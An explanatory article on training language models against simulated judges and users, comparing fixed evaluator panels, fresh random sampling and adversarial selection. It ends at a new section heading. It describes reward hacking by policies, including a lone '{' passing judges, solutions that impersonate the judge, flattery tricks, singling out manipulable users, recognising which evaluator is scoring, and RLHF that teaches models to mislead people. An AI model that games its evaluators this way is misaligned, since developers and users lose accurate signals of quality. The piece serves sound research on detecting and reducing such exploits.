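# Training AI against representative or adversarially chosen evaluators

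## What is training against simulated evaluators?

Training against simulated evaluators improves an AI system, usually a large language model, by having other AI systems score its outputs. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, a mathematical term for a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The evaluator is whatever scores those outputs. For chatbots, it was at first a paid person who read two replies and picked the better one. Increasingly it is a second language model, which acts as a judge or plays a customer, a patient or a student. The method is fast and cheap, but a well-known weakness is that the policy learns to produce whatever the evaluator scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. One proposed remedy is to repeatedly draw new evaluators at random from a population that represents the people the system will serve. Another is to pick the evaluators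 who are hardest to satisfy.

### The training loop

The underlying technique is reinforcement learning, which doesn't require example answers for the policy to imitate. At each training step, the policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, and the evaluator gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy writes new answers for the next step.

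Even small experiments need many scores. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. That makes 76,800 answers to score in a single run, and the study had 36 main runs.

Their algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the mean reward of all the answers to the same prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the evaluator passes or fails each of eight answers. If only one passes, it scores about +2.5. If seven pass, each of them scores about +0.35. A rare success therefore changes the policy a lot, which helps it learn hard problems, but a worthless answer that happens to pass on a hard problem has the same large effect. Lyu and colleagues saw policies adopt worthless answers on hard prompts but never on easy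 ones.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) writes the goal of such training as maximising the expected reward E[r(x, y)], where x is a prompt from the training set, y is the policy's answer and r is the evaluator's score. The evaluator affects this objective only through r, so reward counts the same whether the policy earns it through a good answer or through the evaluator's error.

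### Who or what gives the score

The first evaluators used in training were human raters. In the usual procedure, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a rater sees two answers to one prompt and marks which is better, often on a five-point or eight-point scale. Many applications also collect a thumbs up or thumbs down from users. Buying ratings is slow and expensive. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and the ratings arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. Ratings also become less useful as training changes the model, because they work best when the rated answers come from the current version of the model or a close relative of it.

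The older way around this is a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons until it predicts which answer a rater would prefer. They then use its output as the reward. An LLM judge is a general language model used without that training stage. It receives the question, the answer and some instructions, and returns a verdict. The instructions are often a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria with negative weights for faults. Plesner and colleagues used a rubric for medical questions in which the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. An answer that meets a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3 and commits a fault worth −2 scores (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375.

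In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave their judge a simpler task, which was to decide whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. They sampled the judge eight times per answer and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes gave 0.75. This reduces the effect of the judge's randomness but doesn't correct errors the judge makes consistently, because all eight votes come from the same model.

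A user simulator is a language model that plays a person in conversation. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, explain that developers typically prompt the simulator with a goal (exchange these shoes for another size) and a manner (be concise). The simulator may also assign the reward, but in a coding task, for example, the reward can depend instead on whether the finished program works. Even then, the simulator's quirks affect what the model being trained learns. In Lin and Tomlin's example, a tutor trained with a simulated student who grasps any explanation at once gains nothing by explaining well.

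The most obvious reason to simulate evaluators is that it costs less than using people. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimated that one training experiment would cost $3,150 and take several days with human feedback, compared with $70 and a few hours with simulated feedback. Costs now also vary widely among simulated evaluators. Plesner and colleagues estimated that grading 1,000 health tasks cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, which graded one criterion at a time, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model that graded up to three at a time.

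One attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), far more than people can read at the pace training needs, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They expect today's systems to supply the reward for the next generation. But according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and evaluation still depends on people to establish which answers are right.

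### Exploits, and the flaws behind them

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy improving a measured objective through omissions or artifacts in the measure, without improving the intended outcome. An exploit is a single output that earns a high score because of an evaluator's error rather than its quality.

Some exploits are crude, such as answering a mathematics problem with only "{" or "Thought process:", which certain judges mark as correct. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on models that predict how a software environment will respond, warns that a policy can raise its score by inserting phrases that praise its own prediction. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a policy trained against the judge alone began to add comments impersonating the judge to its solutions. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained them.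 The reward kept climbing while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The reward curve alone would not have shown this decline, but Kenton and colleagues could see it because they had an answer key, which they kept out of the reward. Without an answer key, developers can check the policy with a held-out evaluator, which never supplies training reward, though it may have flaws of its own.

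An exploit that works on one evaluator may fail on another. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 kinds of worthless answer on seven judges, using 471 problems. One judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of the problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from accepted it on 13%. Another judge, xVerify, accepted none of the 14 on more than 0.4%. An error is an individual flaw if only one or a few evaluators in a population make it, and a shared flaw if a large part of the population does. There is no sharp line between the two, and what matters in practice is how common the error is and how much reward it brings.

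There is some reason to worry that simulated evaluators share biases. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Averaging over many evaluators cancels out noise, but it doesn't remove a bias they share.

### Three ways to choose evaluators

Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed provider of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless developers add something to prevent this. Developers now often choose a panel of evaluators once and keep it fixed throughout training, and the panel often has only one member. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) write that systems that interact with people are typically trained with a single language model playing the user.

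Fresh sampling replaces the fixed panel with new, independent draws for every training episode. Someone has to choose the population to draw from: the adult public, a company's customers, or qualified doctors, for example. A panel drawn at random from that population is statistically representative, meaning it reflects the population's mix of views up to sampling error. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois et al.) used an early, related method, randomising among 13 simulated annotators built from different language models and prompts. However, it did this to reproduce the disagreement found among human raters, and the 13 annotators were not a sample of any public.

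Under adversarial selection, the developer looks for evaluators who will give the current policy low scores, and trains the policy against them. The choice of evaluators changes as the policy changes.

These arrangements pursue different goals. Write P for the evaluator population and r_e(π) for the average score that evaluator e gives to policy π. The average objective is

J(π) = E[r_e(π)], with e drawn from P.

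Fresh sampling aims at this directly, since a new random evaluator gives an unbiased reading of J, provided that the draw does not depend on what the policy does. A fixed panel of n evaluators aims at its own mean, (r_1(π) + … + r_n(π))/n. For a policy chosen without reference to the panel, that mean is a fair estimate of J. Training, however, searches for policies that these particular n evaluators like, and the estimate can drift upwards as it does so. The worst-case objective is

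min r_e(π), taken over every e in some allowed set,

which is the score from the least satisfied evaluator. Adversarial selection is an attempt to raise it.

Figures from Lyu and colleagues show that the average and worst-case objectives can favour different policies. Suppose a developer draws one of the three judges above at random for each answer, on hard problems of which the policy can solve about 17%. A policy that writes genuine solutions scores roughly 0.17 with each judge, if the judges mark genuine attempts correctly. A policy that writes only "{" scores about 0.63, 0.13 and almost nothing, for a mean of 0.25. The average objective therefore favours the worthless policy, while the worst-case objective favours the genuine one because xVerify rejects the brace. On the study's easy problems, which the policy solved about 76% of the time, genuine solutions score higher under both objectives.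 Drawing judges at random therefore protects against a flaw only where genuine solutions score higher, averaged over the population of judges, than answers that exploit the flaw.

The minimum is not always the best choice, because it makes the whole objective depend on one evaluator, which may be the one making the mistake. In tests of AI agents with simulated users, *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus refused to play the user in a persuasion exercise, which produced rewards of zero that did not reflect the agents' ability. If a developer had included that simulator in a worst-case objective and it had refused every time, every policy would have scored zero and training would have had no signal. The minimum also does not help against an error that every evaluator in the allowed set makes, because exploiting that error raises the lowest score along with the rest.

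### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The literature uses "adversarial" in two nearly opposite senses. In one, the trainer uses an adversary to put pressure on the policy and so improve it. The adversary may be a demanding evaluator, or a critic trained to attack each answer before the judge votes, as in the debate training of Kenton and colleagues. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the word in this sense when it lists adversarial retraining of reward models among the existing defences.

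In the other sense, the adversary is a targeting adversary, a policy or an outsider that fits outputs to the weaknesses of particular evaluators or influences who evaluates. A policy can do this without malice or a plan, because the ordinary update rule strengthens whatever scored well. Lin and Tomlin warn that reinforcement learning at sufficient scale will discover any "adversarial prompt" that coerces a simulated user into cooperating, even if real people would not cooperate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that policies learned to single out manipulable users even when only 2% of users were manipulable.

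A policy that satisfies very strict evaluators may still exploit gullible ones, and a strict evaluator can also have an exploitable flaw, so mixing up the two senses can lead to wrong conclusions.

A targeting adversary can have four advantages over a trainer who relies on random sampling. It may see which evaluators were sampled and fit its outputs to them instead of to the population. It may influence the sample, for instance by steering dissatisfied users out of a conversation before they rate it. It may recognise the evaluator from a cue, meaning information in the input that reveals who is scoring, and use its exploits only on evaluators they work on. Or it may find a flaw shared by most of the evaluators it could meet, in which case it doesn't need to know which ones were sampled.

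## Do fresh evaluators stop a policy from exploiting particular ones?

If a policy has none of these advantages, fresh sampling does protect against most flaws in individual evaluators. An output that fools one evaluator in ten is wrongly rewarded in about one draw in ten, and if the other nine dislike it, the policy gets more reward by avoiding it. With a fixed panel, the policy can exploit a member's flaw at every step of training.

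### Why random draws lead towards the average

Take a single prompt x. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, r_e(x, y) for the score from evaluator e, and r̄(x, y) for the mean of that score over the whole population P. The average objective for this prompt is a sum over all possible answers:

J = Σ π(y|x) · r̄(x, y).

Nobody can compute r̄ without asking the entire population. REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm from which today's methods descend, makes do with one answer y sampled from the policy and one evaluator e sampled from P. It changes the policy's parameters in the direction

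g = r_e(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x),

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change that most rapidly makes y more likely. The higher the score, the larger the step.

Averaging g over evaluators replaces r_e with r̄, because the choice of evaluator did not depend on the answer. Averaging over answers then weights each one by π(y|x). Since π · ∇ log π equals ∇π, the result is Σ r̄ · ∇π, which is the gradient of J. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives the same derivation for a general score. A single step may point the wrong way, but the steps are not systematically biased towards the evaluators that happened to be drawn.

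Unbiased steps alone don't guarantee that a policy will learn to choose the best action. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that it will in a very simple setting, where the policy repeatedly chooses among a few actions and receives noisy rewards. If one of two actions has the higher mean reward, its probability tends to 1 with any constant learning rate. This result holds in the limit and guarantees nothing about the first 300 steps. Some more aggressive update rules lack even this guarantee, because the policy can settle on the worse action before it has tried the better one often enough.

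### An honest answer against a trick

Suppose every evaluator approves an honest answer with probability 0.7. The policy can also produce a trick. A fraction q of the population has a flaw and always approves the trick, while everyone else approves it with probability 0.4. Under fresh sampling the trick earns, on average,

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6q,

which is more than 0.7 only if q is above 0.5. With q = 0.3 the trick earns 0.58, so it loses.

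The trick loses to the honest answer slowly, because training has to accumulate a small difference over many draws of evaluators. A randomly drawn evaluator that judges both answers has a 17% chance of approving only the trick and a 29% chance of approving only the honest answer. Otherwise, it gives both the same verdict.

The threshold of one half depends on the numbers chosen here. Relative to the honest answer, the trick gains 0.3 with each flawed evaluator and loses 0.3 with each of the others. If the others approved it with probability 0.65, it would lose only 0.05 with each of them and would beat the honest answer once q passed about 14%. Some tricks lose no approval with any evaluator. For example, if adding a line of flattery to an honest answer makes flawed evaluators always approve it and doesn't affect the others, the answer earns 0.7 + 0.3q, which is more than the plain honest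 answer earns, however rare the flaw is. Fresh sampling therefore discourages only exploits that lose approval with other evaluators.

Whether a trick spreads also depends on the policy's current answers, which may be much worse than the honest answer in the example. Lyu and colleagues note that a worthless pattern tends to spread if the judge passes it at a higher rate than the policy's answers to that prompt overall, and that the policy has to produce it before it can spread. Before training, they multiplied how often the policy produced each worthless pattern by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was the first exploited in only six.

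How often the judge accepted a pattern mattered more later in training. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns, and the judge accepted the one the policy produced more often at a lower rate. This more frequent pattern took over first in every run, but by step 300 the better-accepted one had replaced it in three. In the fourth, the better-accepted pattern had disappeared from the policy's outputs, so it could not recover. An honest answer that the policy rarely produces could disappear in the same way, even if the evaluator population prefers it.

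### A fixed panel becomes the objective

If five evaluators are instead drawn once and kept for the whole run, the trick's mean score is 0.4 + 0.12k, where k is the number of flawed members. That is 0.64 with two flawed members and 0.76 with three. A random panel of five has three or more flawed members about 16% of the time. The trick then outscores the honest answer throughout the run, and longer training makes the policy use it more reliably. The updates are still unbiased, but they estimate the gradient of the panel's mean score instead of the population's.

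Larger panels are less likely to be unlucky in this way, but a policy in training tries many outputs and needs only one trick that works. The last column of this table assumes ten tricks like the one above, each relying on a different flaw that 30% of the population has, with the flaws occurring independently.

| Fixed panel size | Chance that one given trick wins | Chance that at least one of ten wins |
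|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 97% |
| 5 | 16% | 83% |
| 11 | 8% | 56% |
| 21 | 3% | 23% |

With fresh sampling each of the ten tricks earns 0.58, and none of them wins in the long run.

The number of candidates also makes ordinary sample-size calculations misleading here. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, a random panel of about 130 evaluators will measure a given policy's average score to within 0.12, with 95% probability. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a survey, points out that this bound applies to a function fixed in advance, whereas machine learning optimises the function. Bounds that account for the search require more samples as the learner's range of choices grows.

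Roboticists met the same problem when they trained controllers in simulated physics. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the simulation optimisation bias. If Ĵ_n is the mean score over n sampled simulators, the bias is

E[max Ĵ_n] − max J,

where each maximum is over policies. It is never negative, and it cannot grow as n grows. In the example, the best achievable average over the population is 0.70. The best score on a fixed panel averages 0.79 with one evaluator and 0.714 with five. That second figure looks harmless because most panels of five do favour the honest answer. In the 16% of cases where they don't, the developer sees a score of about 0.78 for a policy whose true average is 0.58.

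In every setup that Kenton and colleagues tried, a policy trained directly on the rewards of a single fixed judge learned to exploit that judge. Yu and colleagues describe similar overfitting to a single simulated user.

Evaluators drawn at random at every step can still form a fixed panel if they come from a finite list. The survey *Optimization Methods* notes that uniform draws with replacement from a finite set optimise the average over that set, and only draws from P itself optimise the average over P. A list of 50 written personas is therefore a panel of 50. A run the size of those by Lyu and colleagues visits 9,600 prompts, so with one persona per visit, each would come up about 192 times. A list far longer than the number of draws behaves almost like the population, since few of its members come up twice.

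Redrawing from a short list may still help somewhat. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge with a rubric and ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They show that this leaves each answer's expected advantage unchanged apart from a scale factor, so it adds only noise. For their largest model on scientific questions, the score from a stronger judge that gave no reward during training fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used every criterion, but 16.4 points when it dropped about half. Yang and colleagues suggest that the noise most affects answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, though they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, roughly as one would expect if the list still determines the objective.

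### More evaluators per answer

If every answer gets the mean score of a fresh panel of m evaluators, the honest answer still averages 0.70 and the trick 0.58, whatever the value of m. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores falls from about 0.67 with one evaluator to 0.13 with 25 and 0.07 with 100. Less noise makes training steadier and the step size easier to choose, but it doesn't change which answer is best. A majority vote, unlike a mean, can change the ranking because it is not a simple sum of individual scores.

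*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for GRPO. It models an evaluator that passes good answers with one probability and bad answers with another. Training eliminates bad answers if the first probability minus the second is positive, and spreads them if it is negative. The size of the difference mainly affects the speed. In the example, the difference is 0.12 with fresh sampling, −0.06 on a panel of five with three flawed members, and 0.30 if no evaluator has the flaw. By the paper's formula for late training, the trick therefore takes about 2.5 times as long to die out with fresh sampling as it would if no evaluator had the flaw.

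Rad and colleagues also tested the prediction on a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. They added errors to the pass-or-fail rewards, and accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. Because they set the error rates artificially, the experiment provides little evidence about a policy that searches for an evaluator's worst errors.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation introduces a complication. Davis and Recht show that an idealised version of GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p, averaged over prompts, where p is the probability of approval. This is harmless for a single prompt, because the function rises whenever p rises, but it matters if the developer draws one evaluator per prompt and uses it to score all the answers to that prompt. Each pairing of prompt and evaluator is then a separate problem, and the function puts extra weight on near-certain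 approval. In the example, a policy that always uses the trick gets 3.14q + 1.37(1 − q), while one that always answers honestly gets 1.98. The trick therefore scores higher once q passes about 0.35, rather than 0.5.

Drawing a separate evaluator for each answer brings the threshold back to 0.5. But it adds noise when evaluators differ in strictness, since an answer may score well only because a lenient evaluator judged it. To avoid this noise, Yang and colleagues used one set of criteria for all answers to a prompt. Another option is to keep one evaluator per prompt and leave out the division.

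### What the argument requires

The protection depends on four conditions.

1. Every evaluator is a random draw from P, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Independent draws satisfy this, though the survey *Optimization Methods* notes that the theory needs somewhat less: the expectation at each step has to be right given the history so far. Reusing a panel for repeated queries breaks the condition, because the policy has by then adapted to its members.

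2. The input contains no cue about who is judging. A policy that could recognise flawed evaluators would use the trick on them and answer everyone else honestly. It would earn 0.7 + 0.3q, or 0.79 with q = 0.3, and would profit from a flaw of any frequency.

3. The policy's outputs do not change who gives the score. Suppose 60% of the evaluators without the flaw leave when they see the trick. Flawed evaluators then make up 52% of those who remain, and the trick earns 0.71. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) studies the wider problem of models that alter the population they learn from, as when people change their details to get a better classification.

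4. P is the population whose approval the developer actually wants. If 60% of the simulated evaluators have the flaw but only 30% of real users do, the trick earns 0.76 in training and 0.58 in use. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) limits how much a policy trained on randomly drawn simulators can lose in the real environment, provided that the class of simulators is finite or varies smoothly. No such bound covers users who are unlike anyone in P.

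### Average approval is not quality

When all four conditions hold, fresh sampling protects the average score, but a wrong answer can still have a high average score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback raised people's approval of a model's answers without necessarily making them more correct. After the training, people accepted wrong answers substantially more often. On a question-answering task, they also marked more of the wrong answers as correct with complete confidence. New raters from the same population would remove this error only if most of them did not share it.

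The average score may not measure how well the policy serves people on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines whether training on comparisons between pairs of answers leads to high average utility (benefit) across users. It defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. Comparisons can hide how strongly each person prefers an answer. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer answer A, by 0.1 on a common scale, and 40% strongly prefer answer B, by 0.9. A wins most comparisons, and a fresh sample of users will reflect this accurately, but choosing A over B lowers average utility by 0.3.

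## What have training experiments with one and many simulators shown?

A language model simulating a user picks its words partly at random, so two conversations that begin the same way can end differently. Training with one simulator therefore resembles fresh sampling, except that every draw comes from the range of behaviour that one model produces. If real users vary much more than that, more draws from it don't help, because the policy learns to serve the wrong population. Several experiments published in 2026 changed this range and then tested the policies with users who weren't part of training.

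### Simulator collapse

Yu and colleagues use the term "simulator collapse" for a two-stage failure. First, the model playing the user is mode-collapsed, meaning it gives a few typical responses most of the time. The policy then learns a narrow strategy that works on those responses but transfers poorly to other simulators and to real users.

Mode collapse probably comes partly from how developers train chatbots. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to typicality bias, people's systematic preference for more familiar text when they compare two answers. A model trained on their choices learns to give conventional replies, and can keep giving them when a developer asks it to play a customer or a donor.

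The second stage is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a policy has to persuade people to give to charity. "Story people" donate with probability 0.8 after a personal story and 0.2 after statistics, while for everyone else it is the other way round. The policy can also ask a few questions before it chooses, which succeeds with probability 0.7 for both types, because some people lose patience. If a fraction s of users are story people, telling a story every time succeeds with probability

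0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s.

If 40% of the public are story people, the policy should ask first, because always telling a story succeeds only 44% of the time. But if the simulator plays a story person in 95% of conversations, always telling a story succeeds 77% of the time in training, so the policy learns to do that instead of asking.

Always telling a story beats asking first only when s, the share of story people in the simulator, is above about 83%. A simulator that played story people 80% of the time, twice their true share, would therefore still teach the policy to ask first. More variety can help even when the proportions are wrong, as long as the narrow strategy fails often enough.

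### More variety from one model

One way to change a simulator's variety is to change its temperature, which controls how often a language model picks less likely tokens. A temperature of T raises each possible next token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.1, they are raised to the tenth power before rescaling, so a model choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% picks the first about 98% of the time.

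*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two settings. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle customer requests by updating a database, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The reward depended on how closely the database matched the correct final state, not on a score from the simulated customer. They then tested the trained models on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

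The policy trained at the low temperature earned more reward and learned faster. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, however, its retail score peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, while its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer stayed high. The policy trained at temperature 1 earned less reward in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the first policy's. Zeng and colleagues infer that the first policy had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from a predictable simulator. If so, a policy can exploit a simulated user that plays no part in computing the reward, by getting help that another user would not give.

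This is good evidence of overfitting, because the same policy got worse with one customer but not with the other. It is weaker evidence that variety prevents overfitting. A temperature of 1 only restores the model's usual range, so the experiment tested whether narrowing that range does harm, not whether widening it helps. Noisier customers may also only slow the overfitting, in which case the second policy would have declined in a longer run. The comparison also covers only one policy model, one training simulator and one outside tester.

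The main result in *LOGIGEN* is that the fully trained 32-billion-parameter policy succeeded on 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the original model. Here too, some of the gain may not carry over to other users, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing.

A badly collapsed model will keep giving the same replies even at temperature 1. The method in *Verbalized Sampling* changes the prompt instead of the temperature and needs no training. The developer asks the model to write several possible replies with a probability for each, then draws one. In the charity example, the simulator might list replies from an enthusiastic donor, a sceptic who wants figures and someone in a hurry. An ordinary prompt would nearly always produce the enthusiastic donor.

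Yu and colleagues applied this to simulated users on three benchmarks: Persuasion for Good, where one speaker tries to get another to donate to charity; τ²-bench; and CooperBench, where coding agents work together. The largest gain in success on held-out tests, compared with training with a single ordinary simulator, was 9%. This result is more direct evidence about widening the range than the temperature experiment, because the ordinary simulator was the baseline.

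### Several simulators, and simulators that learn

Yu and colleagues' second method, Co-Training, replaces the frozen simulator with a population of simulators that learn alongside the policy. The largest gain rose to 14%. Under both methods, the policy also kept a diversity of behaviour that it lost when trained with one simulator.

Yu and colleagues found a similar gain in a study with real users. This result matters more than the tests with other simulators because language models can share habits that people lack. A policy that exploits such a habit would do well with every simulator but badly with people.

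Co-Training changes two things at once, though. The policy meets several simulators, and those simulators change during training. The step from 9% to 14% doesn't reveal which of the two helped, and they work quite differently. Write S for the distribution of user behaviour that the policy meets in training. Temperature and Verbalized Sampling reshape S within one model. A set of k frozen models, used equally often, replaces it with the mixture

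S = (S₁ + … + S_k)/k.

In the charity example, suppose one model plays story people 95% of the time and two others do so 60% of the time. The mixture contains about 72% story people, which is below the 83% threshold, so the policy learns to ask first. If all three models played story people 95% of the time, the mixture would be no better than any one of them. The benefit comes from differences between the models, so adding similar models helps little.

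While the simulators are frozen, S stays fixed and the averaging argument for fresh sampling applies. Once the simulators learn, S depends on what the policy has done so far, so training no longer has a fixed average to approach. The result then depends on what the simulators learn to do. If they earn reward whenever the task succeeds, they may learn to help the policy in ways that no customer would. Lin and Tomlin similarly warn in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* that self-play with a model not trained to be human-like teaches narrow forms of collaboration that fail with people. If the simulators instead earn reward when the policy fails, they become adversarial evaluators.

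A third possibility is to train the simulator for realism. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) proposes optimising the simulator to reduce the gap between simulated and real users. One flaw it aims to remove is that simulated users tend to agree with the policy's mistakes, which lets the policy earn approval without completing the task. Training for realism could help even with a single simulator.

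Work on cooperative games offers some independent support for using populations. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* reports that agents trained with a population of partners coordinate well with partners they did not train with. But the computation required has kept most of these populations small, and researchers have mainly tried to make the few members as different as possible.

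### What a single simulator can teach

Yu and colleagues write that training with one simulator systematically fails to generalise. In other experiments, much of what a policy learned from one simulator carried over to others. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), policies trained with one simulator improved with all six simulators tested. The average acceptance rate rose by 15.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The six simulators differed greatly in strictness. Before training, both models had an acceptance rate near zero when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user. These gains are relative to the untrained models, so they are compatible with the results of Yu and colleagues. A policy can improve with unfamiliar users, but by less than if it had been trained with a more varied simulator.

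*MIMESIS* is a more demanding test because it compares two training simulators. One was GPT-5.5, prompted to play the user, and the other was a purpose-built model with 9 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on human conversations, users' own accounts of why they wrote what they did, and 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard or adding requirements halfway through, and then froze it. A Qwen3-8B agent was trained for 100 steps with one simulator or the other, then tested in eight environments with nine user models not used in its training.

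The agent's average score across the nine was about 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5, and 29.5 after training with the purpose-built simulator. The purpose-built simulator led to higher scores with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Training with GPT-5.5, an off-the-shelf simulator, produced more than two-thirds of the average improvement that the purpose-built one did.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. In six of the eight environments, training with GPT-5.5 raised the agent's score with all nine unseen users. In the persuasion environment, it lowered the score with all eight users that agreed to play the role (Claude Opus 5 refused), even though the agent had practised persuasion during training.

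| User model in the persuasion test | Before training | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS plus coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.8 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.9 | 22.2 | 26.6 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 13.1 | 9.5 |
| Ditto-8B | 50.4 | 42.5 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Osim-8B | 49.6 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 52.4 |
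| HumanLM-8B | 46.0 | 38.5 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Sotopia-7B | 48.8 | 46.4 | 59.1 | 64.7 |

The average score over these eight users fell from 44.0 to 34.6 after training with GPT-5.5 and hardly changed, at 43.7, after training with the purpose-built simulator. The last column comes from a variant that also coached the agent during training, using the private thoughts the simulator generated before each message. Coaching raised the score with four of the users, by about 20 points with HumanLM-8B, and lowered it with the other four, by about 15 points with Claude Sonnet 5. Evidently, what persuades one simulated user doesn't persuade another, as one would expect from simulator collapse. But the fall after training with GPT-5.5 could have another cause, such as interference from the other tasks the agent was learning. The table can't rule this out, because GPT-5.5 is not among the test users.

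A similar pattern appeared in an environment the agent had not trained on, where it had to work out what the user intends. Training with GPT-5.5 lowered the score with seven of the nine users, while training with the purpose-built simulator raised it with eight. Overfitting to a simulator may therefore do more harm where success depends on how people react than where it depends mainly on finding the right answer.

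*MIMESIS* is evidence that one frozen simulator can be much better than another, but it includes no agents trained with several simulators, so it doesn't show whether a population of simulators would have done better still. It also doesn't establish why the purpose-built simulator won. That simulator may be more realistic, more varied or simply harder to please. On an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, a fixed agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users but in more than 82% when leading general-purpose models played the user. The researchers also trained a version of the simulator without the 13 behaviours, and its realism scores dropped, but they report no agents trained with it.

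These agents also trained for only 100 steps, whereas the decline that Zeng and colleagues observed began after more than 600. Step counts aren't exactly comparable across models and tasks, but a shorter run gives a policy less opportunity to find a simulator's quirks. And all nine test users were language models.

A smaller experiment shows how uncertain such comparisons can be. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on retail tasks with one of two related simulators, gpt-oss-20b or the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each trained model scored higher than the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 points for the smaller simulator and 8.8 for the larger. After eight passes, the two models tied when tested with the larger simulator, and the one trained with the larger simulator led by 3 points when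 tested with the smaller. The test had 34 tasks, each attempted three times, so a gap of 3.9 points is four conversations out of 102. Each model also came from a single training run, so the paper doesn't claim a stable advantage for either simulator.

### Fixed panels against fresh draws

None of these experiments isolates the effect of fresh sampling, though the temperature experiment comes closest. At temperature 0.1, the simulator gives nearly the same reply whenever a conversation repeats, much like a fixed panel with one member, while at 1 it draws a new reply each time. But the low temperature also removes rare replies from the population, so the experiment changes both the population and the redrawing. Verbalized Sampling widens the population, *MIMESIS* replaces it with another, and Co-Training lets it change as the policy learns.

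The evidence is also less direct for judges than for simulated users. Zeng and colleagues took the reward from a database, so their policy exploited how the simulator conversed rather than its verdicts. The rubric experiment by Yang and colleagues redrew the scoring criteria but used only one judge.

A direct test would draw all the training judges from the same population. A developer could assemble 200 judges, built from different models and instructions, and set 50 aside for testing. One group of policies would train with five judges drawn once, at the start, from the other 150. A second group would train with five judges drawn anew from those 150 at every step. Both groups would use the same number of verdicts.

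Such a test would need many runs, because some fixed panels will resist a trick by chance. In the earlier example, a trick that fools 30% of evaluators succeeds on only 16% of fixed panels of five. If the developer did three training runs, each with its own panel, the trick would fail in all three 59% of the time, and the developer might conclude that fixed panels are safe.

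## Can a sample of evaluators fail if the policy sees or influences it?

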